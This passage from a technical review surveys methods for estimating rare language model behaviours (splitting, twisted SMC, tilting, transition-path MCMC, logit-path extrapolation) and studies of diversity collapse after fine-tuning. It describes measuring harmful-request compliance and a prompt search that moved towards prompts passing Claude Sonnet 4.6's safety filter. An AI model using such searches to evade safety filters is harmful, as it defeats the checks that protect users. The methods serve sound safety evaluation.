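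An inaccurate twist makes the estimate less precise. *Foresight* (2026), a general treatment of the method for rare events, notes that the estimate is still unbiased as long as the twist is positive. A twist of zero could remove responses that might still reach the event.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Collecting exact examples by plain sampling can take hundreds of thousands of samples. When the learned twists also guided the choice of tokens, accurate estimates took orders of magnitude fewer samples than with the unmodified model as the proposal. Ordinary importance sampling from the same guided proposal was also accurate, which suggests that most of the gain came from the learned proposal rather than the resampling.

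Training a twist requires information about what leads to the event, which is scarce when the event is rare. Kim, Nam and colleagues describe this problem in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) and address it by repeatedly retraining the base model to produce the desired outputs more often. Intermediate levels may also help, since mildly toxic stories are easier to find than severely toxic ones. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng combined levels with twists in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

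### Splitting without a trained forecast

The same four researchers, with Gustavo Didier, also developed *weighted ensemble* sampling for language models, a method that needs no extra training. They let the target model extend a fixed number of partial responses, all starting with equal weight. At each checkpoint they sort the responses into groups and give every group about the same number of copies, even if its total weight is tiny. Within each group, they pick responses to copy with probability proportional to their weight, then divide the group's total weight equally among the copies. For example, a group of two responses with a total weight of 0.001 might become 100 copies weighing 0.00001 each.

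The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour. It is unbiased because every token comes from the target model and the copying preserves each group's weight, so the choice of grouping affects only the precision.

Liu and colleagues compared several groupings on a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. This is the same test in which a steered proposal did worse than plain sampling. Each run used 14,336 samples. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation over repeated runs, and the efficiency is the variance of plain sampling divided by the method's variance.

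| Method | Final samples showing the event | Spread, per 100,000 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, hidden states then score | 77% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 0.001% | 2.9 | 1 |
| Steered proposal | 45% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 45% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 97% | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 0.1% | 7.0 | 0.2 |

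Grouping by the toxicity score alone produced the largest number of toxic stories but was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the score of a short opening poorly predicts how the story will end. The many toxic stories in such a run probably come from copies of a few openings that survived early selection largely by luck. Their best version avoided this by grouping openings with similar hidden states (the model's internal activations) at first and grouping by score later.

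The best of several versions was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The average estimates don't show clearly which method is more accurate, because the reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The poor result for twisted sequential Monte Carlo conflicts with the large gains that Zhao and colleagues reported. The tests used different measures of accuracy, and a method may be less well tuned when it is run by researchers proposing a competing one.

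On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the same approach gave average errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 54% and 79% on the first two requests and found no hits on the third. But these events had probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, which are high enough to estimate by plain sampling. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, plain sampling would have been at least as precise on the first two requests and less than half as precise on the third. The spreads are uncertain, though, because each is based on only five runs.

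Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated the event's probability about as badly as the steered proposal, but the versions of weighted ensemble that used hidden states were only 1% to 2% off. Weighted ensemble keeps some samples from every group it finds, so its samples still included the milder stories.

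### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations, where small changes are easy to make. Their method, *Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (GA-AMLS), estimates how often random prompts make a small model output a particular token. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* uses the same setting.

They first run 65,536 random prompts and record the activations just before the model's final normalisation. They transform these activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have roughly equal variance, then fit a Student-t distribution to each coordinate, which gives more probability to extreme values than a normal distribution does. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. It reaches zero when the model is about to output the token, and even when the token's logit is far below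 the highest, it shows which changes bring the model closer to outputting it.

The algorithm uses 2,000 particles and keeps the best 40% at each level. Its MCMC steps follow the gradient of the fitted distribution, which moves the particles towards plausible activations, while the thresholds move them towards the target token. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels. If each particle takes 900 steps per level, the total is roughly 40 million score calculations, which is feasible because each one runs only the end of the network.

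If the fitted distribution were exact and the particles independent, the relative standard error would be about 13%. The actual errors are far larger, often more than a factor of four. Repeated runs on the same token differ from each other by much less than that, so most of the error doesn't come from random sampling. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution. Running the algorithm longer would not fix these errors, and they can be present even when repeated runs agree.

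In tuning tests, replacing the Student-t distribution with a normal one typically made the loss about five times higher. An extreme activation may correspond to no possible prompt, in which case the method counts the probability of an activation that the real model can never produce.

GA-AMLS has a smaller overall bias than QLD, whose overestimates are largest for the rarest tokens, but GA-AMLS's errors vary more from one token to the next. This comparison is fairer to QLD than earlier ones because Parulekar and Liu corrected a bug in QLD's public code that had made the method look worse. All the tests used models with one to four layers, so it is unclear whether the fitted distribution would work in a large model.

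A useful score can also be learned. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-written score with a measure of how close a sample's internal representation is to known regions of failure. On images of handwritten digits, where they could check the true error rate, the average error of their estimates was 400 to 500 times lower than with ordinary subset simulation, even after they had tuned subset simulation.

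They also used the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, to study automated attempts to get past a model's safeguards. When at least 1 in 1,000 users was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates agree closely with the reference samples but may not be within 2.6% of the true values. The difference was similar for another type of attack, at 2.9%, but only after recalibration, which requires data on the new attacks.

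### Prompts that make models run on

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the target model's responses. It estimates how often random prompts cause either of two faults. One is over-generation, which usually means a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, measured by

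$$1 - D_2 D_3 D_4$$

where $D_n$ is the share of $n$-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A score of at least 0.99 counts as the event. Both scores are graded, so they can guide the search before it finds a failure.

To make small changes to prompts possible, RARETRAP generates each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers, $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. It uses the embeddings of a second model, the *surrogate*, which represent each token as a list of numbers. For each of 40 positions $\ell$ in the prompt, it computes a point

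$$e_\ell = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell z$$

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings. The matrix $Q$ maps the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is a random rotation that differs for each position. The MCMC steps nudge the numbers in $z$, so the search can move gradually even though the prompt itself changes a whole token at a time.

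The tester first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 produce the event, the tester estimates its probability by plain sampling. Otherwise, the tester increases the sample to 1,000 prompts and starts splitting, with 900 new prompts per level. There were 40 tests, one for every combination of ten open models, two surrogates and two faults. Sixteen ended after the first 200 prompts, and the rest took between 1,900 and 3,700. The table shows some of the estimated probabilities of over-generation.

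| Target model | Surrogate: the target itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.55 | 0.0093 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which changes the probability being measured. Eshra and colleagues report changes of up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest in their results is about 59-fold, for the Nemotron model above. When each model is its own surrogate, the two models get different prompts, and Nemotron runs on about 140 times as often as OLMo. OLMo runs on more often when both get the same prompts, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

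RARETRAP also relies on the mean and covariance of the embeddings. When the researchers ignored these but kept Nemotron as its own surrogate, Nemotron's median response fell from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens. RARETRAP chooses tokens by geometry, so its prompts are not requests that people would normally write. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as controlled comparisons, not forecasts of how often users will see the faults.

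### How accurate the estimates are

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling on four combinations of model, surrogate and fault. In each case, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

Most of the events studied were too common for splitting to save much. For Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate, 2,800 plain samples would estimate the over-generation rate with a relative standard error of about 33%, compared with 14% for splitting with independent copies. None of the events was nearly as rare as 1 in a million, where the expected saving is in the thousands.

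Another of their experiments suggests that the real errors are larger than 14%. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, they estimated that Qwen3-14B writes more than 20,000 tokens on 0.39% of prompts. When they raised the threshold to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose to 0.76%. The true probability can't rise with the threshold, because any response longer than 32,768 tokens is also longer than 20,000. Correlated copies may explain the discrepancy, unless the two runs used different random matrices and therefore different prompts.

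Ties between scores cause a further error, which RARETRAP doesn't correct. Different values of $z$ can produce the same prompt, and different prompts can produce responses of the same length. More than a tenth of the particles may then reach the threshold, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1. In one test with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels. The second level excluded nothing, so its true factor was 1, and multiplying by 0.1 would have made the estimate ten times too low. That test ended without an estimate after 5,500 evaluations. GA-AMLS avoids this error by multiplying by the share of particles that reach each threshold.

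### Two commercial models

Eshra and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for over-generation, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. They used the providers' default sampling instead of greedy decoding, so the probabilities reflect randomness in both the prompts and the responses. From 1,900 evaluations, they estimated that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting exceeds 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the estimate was about 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 evaluations. At a medium setting and a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens, it was about 2.3 in 10,000.

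At that last rate, 3,700 plain samples would contain fewer than one hit on average. Splitting with independent copies would have a relative standard error of about 17%, so here it would need far fewer samples than plain sampling for the same precision, although nobody compared this estimate with one from plain sampling.

Splitting also collects examples of the fault. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts but only about 30% of those at the fourth level, because the search had moved towards prompts that passed the filter. The estimate for Claude therefore applies to the model and its filter together, and could change if the filter did.

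## Tempering, tilting and paths between two models

Splitting discards every sample below a threshold. A tester can instead keep all kinds of response, but make rare ones more common and correct for the change afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to raise the temperature, which requires neither a second model nor a score.

### Two meanings of temperature

Decoding temperature acts on one token at a time. *Tempering whole responses* instead raises the probability of every complete response to the power $1/T$ and normalises once:

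$$P_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} P(x')^{1/T}}$$

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that tempering each token is not equivalent to tempering the whole response, though people often assume it is. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and its ten other responses 0.01 each. Those ten share a first token, which therefore has a probability of 0.1.

At a decoding temperature of 2, the first-token odds become $\sqrt{0.9}$ to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 3 to 1. The ten endings remain equally likely, so the ten responses together get 25%. If we instead temper whole responses, the response with probability 0.9 has weight $\sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.95, and the ten responses have a total weight of $10\sqrt{0.01}$, or 1, so together they get 51%.

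| Setting | Response A | Ten others together |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Temperature 2, per token | 75% | 25% |
| Temperature 2, whole responses | 49% | 51% |
| Temperature 0.5, per token | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole responses | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The difference arises because tempering whole responses multiplies the per-token weight of an opening by $\sum P(\text{ending} \mid \text{opening})^{1/T}$, which here is $10 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 3.2. Above a temperature of 1, this factor favours openings with many possible endings, and below 1 it favours openings with a few likely ones. Calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible ending, so a model can't apply it as it generates each token.

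### When a hot model is a useful proposal

A model sampled at a high temperature can serve as the proposal distribution for importance sampling, and the importance weights are easy to calculate from the logits. But raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more common, including those irrelevant to the behaviour.

Suppose a model nearly always opens with a refusal. One other first token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and always leads to the event. Another 10,000 irrelevant tokens have a probability of 1 in 100 million each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the hit rate from 0.001% to 0.16%. Raising it to 3 lowers the hit rate to 0.10%, because the irrelevant tokens then have most of the probability.

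In this example, the best approach is to raise the temperature for only the first token and sample the rest at the target's own temperature, much like switching back from a steered model. With the first token sampled at a temperature of 2, about 63,000 rollouts would produce 100 hits, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

Sampling every token at a raised temperature works only if the response is short. Suppose that at each step, ten sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the rest. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of a nonsensical token to 9%. A five-token answer then has a 62% chance of avoiding nonsense, but a 100-token answer has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

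Researchers have observed similar limits. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model asked to choose between products gave usable answers up to a temperature of about 1.8. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), some responses at 1.6 and above started coherently but drifted into odd symbols and fragments of other languages. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that raising a model's temperature first made its text more original and then ruined its quality. The useful range is narrow, and a tester should look for it with a few trial runs.

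Tempering whole responses at a high temperature would usually be worse, since there are far more nonsensical endings than sensible ones.

### Tilting towards a score

If a tester has a score function $s(x)$, the proposal can favour high-scoring responses instead of all unlikely ones. The tilted distribution, which Wu and Hilton used for prompts, works for responses too:

$$P_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,P(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)}$$

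$\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt. At $\lambda = 0$ the distribution is the target's, and a negative $\lambda$ favours low scores. The tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the target of any distribution with the same average score, so it changes the target's distribution no more than is needed to reach that score.

Tempering whole responses is a tilt with the log-probability as its score and $\lambda = 1/T - 1$. The optimum of fine-tuning with a KL penalty is also a tilt.

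Tilting can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rare event is a score above 5, which has probability 2.9 in 10 million. A tilt with $\lambda = 5$ moves the mean to 5, so half the samples score above 5. Each of these has an importance weight of $Z(\lambda)e^{-\lambda s(x)}$. If $Z(\lambda)$ is known, about 570 independent samples from the tilted distribution give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 350 million from the original distribution.

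In practice, drawing from the tilted distribution is hard, and nobody knows $Z(\lambda)$ in advance.

### Sampling by rewriting endings

MCMC can sample from the tilted distribution without knowing $Z(\lambda)$. The version that suits language models comes from *transition path sampling*, a technique for simulating rare changes in molecules. It starts from an ordinary response and repeats these steps:

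1. Pick a random point in the current response, $x$.
2. Keep the text before that point and have the target model write a new ending, which gives a new response $y$.
3. Score the new response.
4. Accept it with probability $\min\left(1,\; e^{\lambda(s(y)-s(x))}\,\dfrac{L_x}{L_y}\right)$, where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the lengths of the two responses. Otherwise keep $x$ and count it again.

The target's probabilities cancel out of this rule. The general MCMC rule multiplies two ratios: the probability of $y$ relative to $x$ under the tilted distribution, and the probability of proposing $x$ from $y$ relative to proposing $y$ from $x$. The two responses share their opening, so the target's probabilities for the new and old endings appear once in each ratio and divide out. This leaves the change in score and the ratio of lengths, which corrects for longer responses having more places to cut.

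Faria and Smith (2025) use this rule in *Sample, Don't Search* to sample from the distribution that optimal fine-tuning would produce, without training the model. They point out that it needs no logits, only the ability to continue a given opening, so it can work with closed models whose interface allows that.

In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues illustrate the steps with a tilt towards text that is harder to read. The current response continues "The sky is" with "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86 for readability. A new ending, "blue, radiant and dazzling", scores 2.26, so the chain accepts it. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. With a tilt of 0.1, the chain has an 87% chance of accepting this 1.35-point drop, but here it rejects the change.

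A programming shortcut can bias the method. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found that some earlier code regenerated an ending only up to the length of the current response, so responses could get shorter but never longer. In a small example with an exact answer, the flawed chain ended with half the probability in the wrong place, however long it ran. Their fix lets every new ending run to the same maximum length.

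Even a correct chain can be very slow. In a 500-token response, only 1% of cuts fall in the first five tokens, where safety training changes the model most. If the target produces a non-refusal once in 10,000 tries, a chain that starts with a refusal takes about a million steps to reach a non-refusal, compared with 10,000 rollouts for plain sampling. A score that varies among refusals might help.

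The opposite problem occurs once a chain has found a high-scoring response. A cut near the start discards nearly everything that produced the score, so the new response is usually ordinary and the chain rejects it. As a result, the chain keeps rewriting the last few words of the same response.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, observed this kind of stagnation when tempering whole responses at low temperatures, a technique that Karan and Du use to improve answers to maths problems. Over 400 steps, the colder chains accepted almost nothing except more probable responses and stayed near the ones they had found. That may be good enough for a maths problem, where the user needs only one good answer, but not for estimating a probability, because the estimate depends on how often each kind of response appears.

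### Annealing and parallel tempering

*Annealing* increases the tilt in small steps, using the last response at each strength as the starting point for the next. Neighbouring distributions are similar, so the chain never has far to move. But once the chain gets stuck, increasing the tilt makes it harder for the chain to escape.

*Parallel tempering* runs copies of the chain at several strengths simultaneously and sometimes proposes that two copies exchange responses. If the copies have strengths $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ and current scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, they accept the exchange with probability

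$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)(s_j-s_i)}\right)$$

An exchange that gives the stronger tilt the higher score is always accepted. If the copy with a tilt of 0.1 scores 9 and the copy with a tilt of 0.3 scores 14, an exchange would give the stronger tilt the lower score, but it is still accepted 37% of the time. The strongly tilted copy can therefore leave a response it would otherwise keep, while the weakly tilted copies continue to explore.

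Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran parallel tempering on language models, with copies that tempered whole responses to different degrees. Exchanges between copies took almost no extra computation, because the copies had already stored the log-probabilities needed for the exchange rule. If neighbouring tempering strengths are too far apart, exchanges are rare and the copies are effectively isolated, so the researchers recommend spacing the strengths to make all neighbouring pairs exchange equally often.

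The method answered maths, science and coding questions more accurately than a single chain did. But it was designed to improve answers, and the paper did not test whether the samples gave accurate tail probabilities. Exchanges between copies also can't produce a form of the behaviour that no copy has found. The untilted copy explores no faster than plain sampling, and usually more slowly, because its successive responses share text.

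### Recombining samples from several tilts

Samples from one tilt cover a limited range of scores. *Umbrella sampling* combines samples from several tilts and treats them as draws from a single mixture. If $N_j$ of the $N$ samples come from strength $\lambda_j$, a response's importance weight is

$$w(x) = \left[\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\frac{e^{\lambda_j s(x)}}{Z(\lambda_j)}\right]^{-1}$$

and the tail probability is the sum of the hits' weights divided by $N$. The target's probabilities cancel here too. The constants $Z(\lambda_j)$ are still unknown, but the same samples can estimate them:

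$$Z(\lambda_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w(x_n)\,e^{\lambda_j s(x_n)}$$

Each equation depends on the other, so the *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio* (MBAR) solves them together, for example by guessing the constants, then recalculating the weights and constants until they stop changing. The constant for the untilted target is 1, which sets the scale for the others.

Intermediate tilts help for much the same reason that intermediate levels help in splitting. In the normal example above, estimating $Z(5)$ directly with a 10% error would take about 7 trillion plain samples. With ten steps of 0.5, each step estimates only the ratio between neighbouring constants, and about 2,800 independent samples in total are enough.

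The scores from neighbouring tilts must overlap, or we can't tell from the samples how probable one range of scores is relative to the other. Dorman and colleagues measure the overlap as the chance that a sample from one tilt could be attributed to its neighbour, and use 0.03 as the minimum.

### The far tail of children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested annealing and MBAR on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple stories. Every response was 100 tokens long and continued the same opening about an animal in a forest. One score was the response's log-probability. The other was the automated readability index:

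$$4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

An index value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The index was capped at 15 because some responses had both extreme values and high probabilities, and the chains rarely left them.

For each score, they ran ten chains towards high values and ten towards low ones, with 40,000 steps at each of ten strengths. This produced 8 million responses and about 400 million new tokens, because each step rewrote about half of a response. They added 200,000 plain samples and compared the result with a separate run of about 4.2 million plain samples (420 million tokens).

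An event needs a probability of about 1 in 4 million to appear once, on average, in that many plain samples. The tilted chains gave estimates down to about 1 in 100 trillion. In their slides, Dorman and colleagues call this a 100-million-fold improvement, based on roughly a million samples, but counting all 8 million responses makes it closer to 10-million-fold. Both figures measure how far into the tail the method reached, not how precise its estimates were there. The method also reached further than plain sampling for nearly all the tails of four other story openings.

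To check convergence, they discarded the first 10% of each chain and calculated the *Gelman–Rubin statistic*, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 means the chains agree. They rejected every strength where the value was 1.1 or more. Under their formula, this limit still allows the chains' averages to differ by about a third of the standard deviation within a chain, and the statistic can't detect a region that all the chains have missed.

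Dorman and colleagues also compared the full results with those from the first half of each chain's samples at every strength. In parts of the tail, doubling the length changed the estimate by nearly as much as the estimate itself. They conclude that these values are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The change was often as large as the margin of error, so they recommend running longer chains before adding more chains.

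Many of the hardest responses to read consisted of repeated syllables rather than sophisticated prose. In one, a character's name turned into a long string of "ru". Adding a single 120-letter word like this to a story of 50 four-letter words raises the readability index by about 11 points, nearly the whole range from a young child to a university student.

The model gave some of this text a high probability even though nothing like it appeared in the training stories. Very probable text often seems to be repetitive. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes earlier evidence that GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of small models, produce repetitive text at low temperatures.

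The estimates still apply to the event as defined, which is a high readability index, but they are weak evidence of how often the model writes complicated sentences. To measure that, a tester would have to exclude gibberish from the event and use a score that doesn't reward it. Otherwise the chains would mostly sample gibberish.

### Extending a trend between two models

Tilting requires a graded score. If the tester has a less safe variant of the target, another option is to mix the two models and see how quickly the behaviour becomes rare as the mixture approaches the target. Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced this method, called *logit-path extrapolation*, in 2026. At every step, both models read the text so far, and the next token comes from a weighted average of their logits:

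$$v_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{variant}} + \alpha\,v_{\text{target}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the interpolated model is the variant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the target. The log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$. The tester hopes that the logarithm of the behaviour's rate also changes linearly, so that they can measure the rate where the behaviour is common and extrapolate to the target.

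One experiment mixed the target model, Qwen 3 4B, with a variant modified to refuse less. For each of 200 harmful requests, the search started near the target and moved towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten rollouts at each point, until at least half of them complied. It then moved back towards the target, drawing up to 100 rollouts per point, until none complied. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the compliance rates gave the estimate for the target.

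The test used requests that the target had not complied with in 100 rollouts. The task was to separate requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never complied with. Each method was scored by the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. Logit-path extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it also beat importance sampling.

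This saving applies to ranking requests, which is easier than estimating their probabilities. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would be the same. The groups are also imprecise, since a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliance in 100,000 rollouts.

The comparison with importance sampling used the less-refusing variant alone as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used, so it did not test the best version of the method. Their saving of 10 to 20 times was for estimating probabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the 30-fold saving here.

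### When the line bends

In the simplest case, where a single choice between two tokens decides the event, the logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in $\alpha$. When the event is rare, its odds and probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the rate is nearly a straight line too. The line bends as the rate approaches 1, which is why the fit uses only rates below 50%.

For longer responses, Reichherzer and colleagues stress that the straight line is only an empirical pattern. Suppose a behaviour takes two forms, and each form's rate falls exponentially at its own speed. The logarithm of the total rate then curves upwards, because the slower-falling form makes up more of the total near the target. A line fitted near the variant mostly follows the faster-falling form, so it underestimates the target's rate. In the earlier example, it misses insult B for the same reason importance sampling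 does.

Small samples also cause large errors. If 30% of rollouts comply at $\alpha = 0.3$ and one of 100 complies at $\alpha = 0.6$, the line predicts a rate of about 1 in 10,000 for the target. If three of the 100 comply instead, the prediction rises to 14 in 10,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues reduce this error by measuring the slope at a single point. The slope of the log failure rate equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failures sampled there change with the mixture. It can be calculated from those samples using the two models' token probabilities alone. On 32 test cases, with the same number of labelled rollouts for each method, the typical error was a factor of 1.35 with this method and 2.11 with a line fitted to four points.

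One study mixed versions of Qwen3-8B with different amounts of training in secure coding, and extended the path beyond the less-trained version until failures were common. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from plain sampling. Measuring further from the target, by the distance between the two models, left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three.

These tests also show that a line can succeed even when the amplified model doesn't produce the target's failures. In one coding task, none of the target's failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, but the line's estimate was only 31% too high. In another task, where 12% of the target's failures also appeared in the amplified samples, the line's estimate was about eight times too low.

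The tester can't use the amplified samples alone to tell these cases apart. The samples show how much the line bends only at the point of measurement, but the possible error from bending depends on the sharpest bend anywhere along the path and grows with the square of the distance to the target.

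## Collecting examples, from harmless minority answers to unwanted behaviour

The methods so far all estimate a rate. Often a developer would rather have the rare responses themselves, to find out what causes them or to train the model differently. Collecting examples is easier than estimating a rate because the tester can sample from any model and keep only the responses of interest, without calculating importance weights.

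A heavily steered model may produce text that the target model would almost never write. Each example should therefore include its probability under the unmodified target, given the original prompt. One pass through the target is enough to calculate this probability.

This probability is also a lower bound on the query risk, because the response is one of those that count as the event. The bound can be useful for a one-word answer, but any particular long answer is so improbable that the bound is uninformative. Testers therefore usually take the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities and compare it with the same mean for ordinary responses.

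The average token probability helps identify gibberish, but it can stay high even when a single unlikely token makes the whole response rare. Suppose every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, except for one near the start that has a probability of 1 in a million because the model nearly always refuses there. That token makes the response 900,000 times less likely but lowers the geometric mean only from 0.90 to 0.78. A tester should record the lowest token probability as well as the average.

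### How fine-tuning narrows harmless answers

Many suppressed answers are harmless. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, with a slight preference for 7. The fine-tuned versions strongly preferred 7, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned versions most often gave ten different numbers, which happens in about one in 650 random sequences.

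The same narrowing made the models easier to beat at rock paper scissors. Against an opponent programmed to exploit each model's move probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49% of rounds, while Meta's fine-tuned version lost 67%. Human judges in a small poetry contest rated the base models' poems the most original.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which variety disappears. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 in the finished models. The version trained to reason lost most of its variety while imitating two teacher models, and its losses were largest on questions about values and questions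 that invite common misconceptions. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly, without imitation, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a coding test. Their samples also can't show whether a minority answer has disappeared or only become rare. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of sets of 16 samples, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cut-off, which makes rare answers even rarer.

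The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also often gave similar responses.

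*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that a similarity of 0.8 is a weak threshold. Two responses that answer the same request with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so their results still show some narrowing. Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be.

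Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the models also compared time to 36 other things, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors.

Fine-tuning can also restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured how often two independent answers to a survey question match. For three of the four instruction-tuned models tested, the typical rate was 1.6 to 2.9 times that of real respondents. Further fine-tuning on survey answers brought all four models close to the human rate.

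### How a taste for the typical creates tail events

An answer can become rare without anyone disliking it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who rate responses prefer familiar text, so that the learned reward is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum of fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

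$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, this is the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 2, base-model odds of 600 to 1 between two answers become 360,000 to 1. To test whether people prefer typical responses, Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 and 0.65 using two different base models.

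### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized sampling* asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a stated probability. Zhang and colleagues tested it on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses per topic in lists of five. The responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from repeated requests for a single answer. Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at different stages of Tulu 3 70B's training. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After preference training, the score was 10.8% with requests for a single answer and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

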